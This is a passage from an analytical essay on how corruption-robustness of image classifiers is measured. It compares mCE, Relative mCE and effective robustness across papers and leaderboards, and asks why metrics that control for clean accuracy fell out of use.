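Training the model on distortions like those in the test raised its average accuracy on distorted pictures by about 30 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Anyone who saw only these scores and controlled for clean accuracy would mistake the effect of this training for a very large gain in general robustness.

The comparison with people used 58 models and 19 students, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to pick one of the 16 classes. The best person and the best model were about equal on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on the other three distortions. Choosing the best of 58 models separately for each condition favours the models somewhat, but those three gaps are large. The models also made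 different mistakes from people, so matching human accuracy didn't mean they classified pictures the way people do.

This result shows that web-trained models do well on some strange distortions they were not trained on, which counts against the most sceptical reading, that they do well only on familiar ones. LAION-C can test this only while its distortions stay out of training data, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.

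### When nobody outside knows the training data

When models have different training data, a single effective robustness score mixes at least three things. Roughly,

$$\rho\approx r+b\,u+v,$$

where $r$ is the robustness we want to measure, $u$ is how many points of clean accuracy the model loses because the clean test doesn't match its training data, $b$ is the slope of the baseline, and $v$ is what it gains from having seen pictures like those in the shifted test. One score can't separate three unknowns.

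For zero-shot CLIP on ImageNetV2, $\rho$ is 5.9 points and the slope of the line near CLIP's accuracy is about 1.2. If CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is only 5 points lower than its general ability would predict, that gap accounts for all of $\rho$. A gap of this size is plausible because training a classifier on ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there by 9.2 points. In contrast, nearly all of the 30-point gain for the CLIP model trained on LAION-C is $v$.

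A second clean test addresses $u$, and new distortions or filtered training sets address $v$, but all of these methods require knowing what data the model was trained on. Shi and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly apply to models with private training data, which include OpenAI's original CLIP. Even public data may not be enough for models produced by WiSE-FT, a technique they tested that averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Starting from models trained on LAION, WiSE-FT still showed 4.7 points of effective robustness when measured with two clean tests, but they drew no firm conclusion because the training distribution of an averaged model is unclear.

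Outsiders can still measure a closed model's accuracy on foggy or blurred pictures. They can also compare two versions of the model if the developer says that both were trained on the same data. But they can't tell from the scores how much of that accuracy the model would keep on pictures with a kind of damage that wasn't in its training data.

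## Did evaluation move away from controlled metrics, and why?

Ren and colleagues write that early researchers on corruption robustness proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but that later work "drifted away from these metrics" towards evaluations that correlate more closely with capability. This is part of why they distrust voluntary controls. The early proposal they mean is Hendrycks and Dietterich's, so their criticism is largely that later work moved away from Relative mCE.

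Ren and colleagues cite only the CLIP paper as evidence that evaluation moved away from controlled metrics. This is an odd choice because the paper reported no mCE and based its main robustness comparison on effective robustness, which adjusts for clean accuracy, so it can't show that researchers stopped making that adjustment. The paper is a better example of an evaluation that follows capability, since its test sets included ImageNet-A, where Ren and colleagues measured a 97.9% correlation with capability.

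Ren and colleagues also credit three later methods, AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix, with making models more robust without necessarily making them more capable. All three papers used mCE to measure performance on ImageNet-C. So a direct metric can apparently sometimes be good evidence of robustness on its own, and it is important to know when it is.

### What later papers reported

Several of the best-known follow-ups introduced training methods. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used one network to label pictures from a collection of 300 million, then trained a second network on those labels, adding noise during training. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method of that name, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment. *PixMix* (Hendrycks,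 Zou and colleagues, 2021) mixed training pictures with fractals and with images that strongly activate parts of a network.

The table compares these papers with several others. MAE, ConvNeXt and DINOv2 are general-purpose vision models from 2021 to 2023, and their entries describe how they appear on the public leaderboard *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*.

| Work | Score under corruption or shift | How clean accuracy enters | What it compares |
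|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019 | mCE and Relative mCE | Subtracted in Relative mCE | Mostly different networks |
| Xie and colleagues (Noisy Student), 2019 | Accuracy and mCE | Listed separately | Different networks in the headline, one network in the full results |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (AugMix), 2019 | Corruption Errors and mCE | Listed beside mCE | Methods on ResNet-50 |
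| Hendrycks and colleagues (DeepAugment), 2020 | mCE, error on ImageNet-R | Subtracted on ImageNet-R, plotted for ImageNet-C | Mostly methods on ResNet-50 |
| CLIP, 2021 | Accuracy on natural shifts | Effective robustness | Different networks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (PixMix), 2021 | mCE | Tested separately | Training methods |
| MAE, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 | mCE | Not on the leaderboard | Different networks |
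| DINOv3, 2025 | mCE | Listed separately | Different networks |
| *Suppress and Diversify*, 2026 | mCE | Listed beside mCE, subtracted in one analysis | Each network with and without the method |
| Ponnock, 2026 | Accuracy on natural shifts | Divided, or matched between models | Ways of training one architecture |

Relative mCE appears only in the first row of the table, so Ren and colleagues are right to that extent. The table lists prominent works, not a random sample, but Drenkow and colleagues' review supports the same conclusion, since most of the image classification studies it covered used ordinary accuracy. The metric that replaced Relative mCE, mCE, also follows capability more closely. Among the eleven networks tested in 2019, mCE had a rank correlation of 97% with clean accuracy, compared with 69% for Relative mCE.

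"Drift" may be misleading, though, because there is little sign that researchers ever used Relative mCE widely. Even Hendrycks and Dietterich reported it when comparing architectures but gave only the mCE for several ways of improving robustness. Histogram equalisation, which evens out a picture's contrast, lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. Training on ordinary pictures together with copies in different artistic styles lowered it to 69.3. They reported that histogram equalisation hardly changed clean error, but they did not report clean error for training on stylised pictures, where it probably mattered. When the AugMix team trained a ResNet-50 on such pictures, its clean error rose from 23.9% to 27.2%.

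Some later papers controlled for accuracy without using Relative mCE. In the DeepAugment paper, Hendrycks and colleagues plotted ImageNet-C accuracy against clean accuracy and argued that combining DeepAugment with AugMix broke the trend. They also tested several methods on clothing photographs with unusual viewpoints, sizes and zooms. Using the reasoning behind effective robustness but not its formula, they concluded that no method substantially improved shifted performance beyond what clean performance explained.

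### Different training, same network

A direct metric is much safer when researchers apply every method to the same network. The AugMix paper did this with ResNet-50 and reported a Corruption Error for each of the 15 corruption types, so readers can calculate the Relative mCEs it left out.

For example, AugMix has a Corruption Error of 65 on Gaussian noise, where AlexNet's error is 88.6%, so AugMix's error is 0.65 × 88.6%, or 57.6%. Subtracting its clean error of 22.4% gives a rise of 35.2 points, which is 78% of AlexNet's rise of 45.1. Repeating this for all 15 corruption types and averaging the results gives the last column below, accurate to a few tenths of a point before rounding.

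| Version of ResNet-50 | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9 | 80.6 | 115 |
| Random AutoAugment | 23.6 | 76.1 | 105 |
| Patch Uniform | 24.5 | 74.3 | 98 |
| MaxBlur pooling | 23.0 | 73.4 | 101 |
| Stylised pictures | 27.2 | 73.3 | 88 |
| AutoAugment | 22.8 | 72.7 | 99 |
| AugMix | 22.4 | 68.4 | 92 |
| AugMix and stylised pictures | 25.2 | 64.9 | 75 |

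(MaxBlur pooling makes a small change to the network itself. The other methods change only the training pictures or the training objective.)

Across these eight versions, the rank correlation between mCE and clean accuracy is only about 10%, compared with 97% across the eleven networks of 2019. Eight models are too few for a precise figure, but we would expect a large difference because clean errors range only from 22.4% to 27.2% here, compared with 21.0% to 43.5% in 2019. With so little variation in clean accuracy, most of the variation in mCE has to come from something else.

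Subtracting clean error does not change the ranks of the best version and the two worst, but it unhelpfully reverses the order of AugMix and training on stylised images. The network trained on stylised images makes more mistakes than AugMix on clean images and on 13 of the 15 corruption types. It gets the better Relative mCE because its clean error is 4.8 points higher, which leaves less room for its error to rise on corrupted images.

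Using the same network doesn't guarantee the same clean accuracy, however. *Suppress and Diversify* introduces a training method that finds the parts of a network whose outputs change least under corruption and adds varied copies of them. The paper reports these results for two networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | mCE, before and after | Approximate rise in error under corruption, before and after |
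|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7%, 74.5% | 76.7, 72.4 | 36 points, 32 points |
| VGG19 | 73.9%, 75.9% | 81.6, 79.7 | 38 points, 39 points |

The last column multiplies each mCE by AlexNet's average error on corrupted images (78.9%) and subtracts the network's clean error. The mCE improved for both networks, but VGG19 improved by about 1.5 points on corrupted images and 2 points on clean ones, so better general accuracy could explain its whole improvement. ResNet-50 improved on corrupted images while getting slightly worse on clean ones, which is much stronger evidence that the method makes networks more robust.

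The training recipe also matters. With a modern recipe, including stronger augmentation and better optimisation, a ResNet-50 in the same paper reaches 80.7% clean accuracy and an mCE of 66.5, compared with 72.8 for AugMix with the older recipe. Anyone who tested a new method with the modern recipe against a baseline with the old one could therefore credit the method with a ten-point gain that came from the recipe.

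For similar reasons, scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the network and method have the same names. The mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix is 68.4 in the original paper, 65.3 on the leaderboard and 72.8 in *Suppress and Diversify*. Researchers sometimes use different versions of a method. The PixMix team, for instance, trained AugMix without one part of its training objective because that part needs at least three times the memory. But even the standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 in one paper and 80.6 in another, with a clean error of 23.9% in both.

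### Different networks on one leaderboard

Xie and colleagues published Noisy Student a month before AugMix appeared. Their headline result is a reduction in mCE from 45.7 to 28.3, but the first score comes from a ResNeXt-101 trained on tagged Instagram pictures and the second from an EfficientNet-L2 trained with Noisy Student. The comparison therefore changes the network, the data and the training method at once.

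It also changes the size of the test pictures. Increasing the width of the ImageNet-C pictures from 224 to 299 pixels alone lowers the mCE of EfficientNet-L2 without Noisy Student from 47.5 to 42.5.

The paper's full results include a fairer comparison on the larger pictures, where Noisy Student lowers the same network's mCE from 42.5 to 28.3. The headline figure therefore overstates the gain by about 3 points. Clean accuracy rises from 85.5% to 88.4%, and accuracy on corrupted pictures rises from 66.6% to 77.8%. Because the network gained almost four times as many points on corrupted pictures as on clean ones, the improvement would also show up under a controlled metric.

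Leaderboards usually don't offer a fairer comparison. *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C* ranks 41 entries by mCE. It marks those that used extra training data but doesn't list clean accuracy. Twelve entries use ResNet-50, and the best of them comes 27th. The list mixes at least three ways of lowering the mCE:

| What changes | Example | mCE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Training method and small changes to the network | ResNet-50, standard and with PushPull-Conv and PRIME | 76.7, 49.95 |
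| Size | DINOv2, smallest and largest | 54.4, 28.2 |
| Training data | CAFormer-B36, without and with the larger ImageNet-21K | 42.6, 31.8 |

Going from the smallest DINOv2 model to the largest lowers the mCE by 26 points, about as much as the best robustness method on the leaderboard does for ResNet-50. The smallest model has 21 million parameters and the largest has 1.1 billion, according to OpenCodePapers' copy of the leaderboard. Someone who sees only the ranking can't tell whether a model did well because of a robustness method, its size or its data.

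The leaderboard also labels entries that set a record. The first three, from 2018 to June 2020, used ResNet-50, and the seven since May 2021 all used other networks. But the list leaves out Noisy Student, whose 28.3 from 2019 would still rank second, 0.1 behind DINOv2. The change from testing methods to ranking models may therefore be less clear than these records make it look.

Some researchers were already comparing different networks by mCE in the year Hendrycks and Dietterich published their ICLR paper, while others tested methods on a single network. *Suppress and Diversify* still tests its method on a single network in 2026. The two practices have coexisted, although the record results now come from comparisons between different networks.

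### Does the 2019 conclusion still hold?

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. This still holds for those networks. A standard ResNet-50 has a Relative mCE of 105 in their results and about 115 in the AugMix team's, so by this measure it is no more robust than AlexNet.

The conclusion doesn't hold for ResNet-50 with better training. Combining AugMix with stylised pictures lowers its Relative mCE to about 75. Corruption then adds about 26 points to its error, compared with 40 with standard training and 35 for AlexNet. Clean accuracy fell, so it can't explain the improvement.

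For newer networks, papers often publish only the average over the 15 types, which allows just a rough estimate. One can convert the mCE into an average error, subtract clean error, and divide by AlexNet's average rise of 35.4 points. For the original ResNet-50 this gives 103, close to the published 105. The results for newer models are much lower:

| Model | Clean error (%) | Average error under corruption (%) | Rise as a share of AlexNet's |
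|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-base | 16.0 | 42.3 | 74% |
| EfficientNet-L2 with Noisy Student | 11.6 | 22.2 | 30% |
| DINOv3 | 11.6 | 15.5 | 11% |

The first row uses the scores in *Suppress and Diversify*, and the second uses Xie and colleagues' published accuracy on the larger pictures. The DINOv3 estimate is the least certain, because a one-point mistake in its average error would change the share by about 3 percentage points. Even so, the rise in error is now far smaller than AlexNet's, which is a large improvement on a measure that showed no progress in 2019.

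It is less clear how much of this progress would carry over to unfamiliar corruptions, since DINOv3's huge training set may include corruptions like those in ImageNet-C. The leaderboard entry for the largest ConvNeXt includes a note that its training augmentations overlap with ImageNet-C. Relative mCE doesn't correct for a model having trained on similar corruptions.

### Where controlled metrics survived

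Controlled metrics remained common in some neighbouring fields, often next to a direct metric. In 2019, Michaelis and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. They reported a detector's mean performance under corruption (mPC) and also its relative performance under corruption:

$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

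A detector that scores 40 on clean pictures and 24 on corrupted ones has an rPC of 60%. Unlike Relative mCE, rPC doesn't need a reference model. Robo3D, a 2023 benchmark for the laser scanners that self-driving cars use, similarly reports an mCE together with a resilience rate, which is the share of clean performance that remains under corruption.

Recent work on other kinds of model also controls for baseline performance. *VLM-RobustBench* and *BRUCE*, both from 2026, measure losses relative to clean accuracy, and *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for language models' performance on familiar data.

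In image classification, *Suppress and Diversify* uses mCE for its main results but a controlled metric to study how networks work. The researchers took a trained ResNet-18 and measured how much corruption changed the output of each channel in its first stage, relative to the change in the image. They then switched off either the steadier half of the channels or the other half, and trained a new final layer on clean data. The version that kept the steadier channels lost less accuracy under corruption. That fits their explanation, but a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that this version made fewer mistakes.

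They call this drop the "robustness gap" and cite Taori and colleagues for it, but Taori's effective robustness measures the distance from a fitted trend. Ponnock defines "effective robustness" as a simple ratio, acknowledging that this differs from the original definition, because a ratio doesn't depend on scale when comparing models of similar accuracy. So researchers have kept the idea of controlling for accuracy, but they use the same names for different calculations, which can give opposite results.

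### Why Relative mCE didn't catch on

The AugMix results don't support the simplest explanation, that researchers prefer whichever metric makes their gains look larger. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mCE by 12 points and its Relative mCE by about 24. With stylised pictures added, the reductions were 16 and about 41 points. The paper left out Relative mCE, even though it would have shown the larger gains.

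The incentive to leave out a controlled metric is stronger for someone whose model improved mainly through general accuracy. A company with a model like VGG-19, which beats AlexNet on mCE but not on Relative mCE, has an obvious reason to report only mCE. Noisy Student's headline comparison also made its gain look larger, but it did so by changing the network and the data, not by avoiding a controlled metric. The appeal of large gains is therefore a plausible explanation in some cases, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the change.

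The follow-up papers also show an understanding of the issue, and Hendrycks himself co-wrote AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix. For calibration, AugMix and PixMix both use the RMS error, which largely leaves accuracy out. An appendix to AugMix even explains how this error differs from the Brier score, the distinction that Ren and colleagues later used as their model case. So the same researchers chose a metric that separates out accuracy for calibration and one that doesn't for corruption.

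Software and leaderboards do favour mCE. The *CorruptionError* documentation page for MMPretrain, a widely available image classification toolbox, describes an mCE calculator and doesn't mention Relative mCE, though it names the paper that proposed both. OpenCodePapers lists a second score for 14 of its 47 entries, but judging by the values, this is plain accuracy on corrupted images.

These tools may have kept mCE in use, but they probably aren't why researchers first chose it. In 2019, the AugMix paper already described dividing by AlexNet's errors as the convention. Relative mCE also needs no extra tests, only a subtraction for each corruption type. Missing data are a bigger obstacle for readers, who can't calculate Relative mCE from a leaderboard that gives only mCE but can easily do so from the full table in the AugMix paper.

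There were good reasons to doubt controlled metrics, and some of the evidence comes from these same papers. Adversarial training often reduces the drop in accuracy by making the network worse on clean images:

| Test and training | Clean error (%) | Shifted error (%) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 23.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, adversarial | 17.3 | 27.2 | 9.9 |
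| Corrupted CIFAR-10, AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet-R, standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-R, adversarial | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| ImageNet-R, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

Averaged over four networks from the AugMix paper, adversarial training cuts the rise in error on corrupted CIFAR-10 by more than half but prevents few mistakes. In the DeepAugment paper's results on ImageNet-R, it has the smallest rise of the ten networks compared but makes the most mistakes. A researcher who ranked methods by the rise alone would choose it over DeepAugment and AugMix.

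Still, there is no evidence that such results led researchers to abandon Relative mCE. The AugMix paper doesn't give a reason for leaving it out, and the DeepAugment paper reports the rise in error despite the misleading result for adversarial training.

The best-supported explanation for the move away from controlled metrics, at least for the leaderboards, is that the aim changed. Recent record-holders differ in architecture, size and training data, and the ranking suits people who want the model that makes the fewest mistakes on corrupted images and have little use for Relative mCE. The ranking is misleading when someone cites a new record as progress in robustness, because the record may have come from a larger network or more data.

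The change of aim doesn't explain why the AugMix paper, which tested methods on one network, left out Relative mCE. Controlling for clean accuracy would have added little there, since the versions of the network had similar clean accuracy and the paper reported it for each one. This is probably why the authors left the metric out, although they don't say so.
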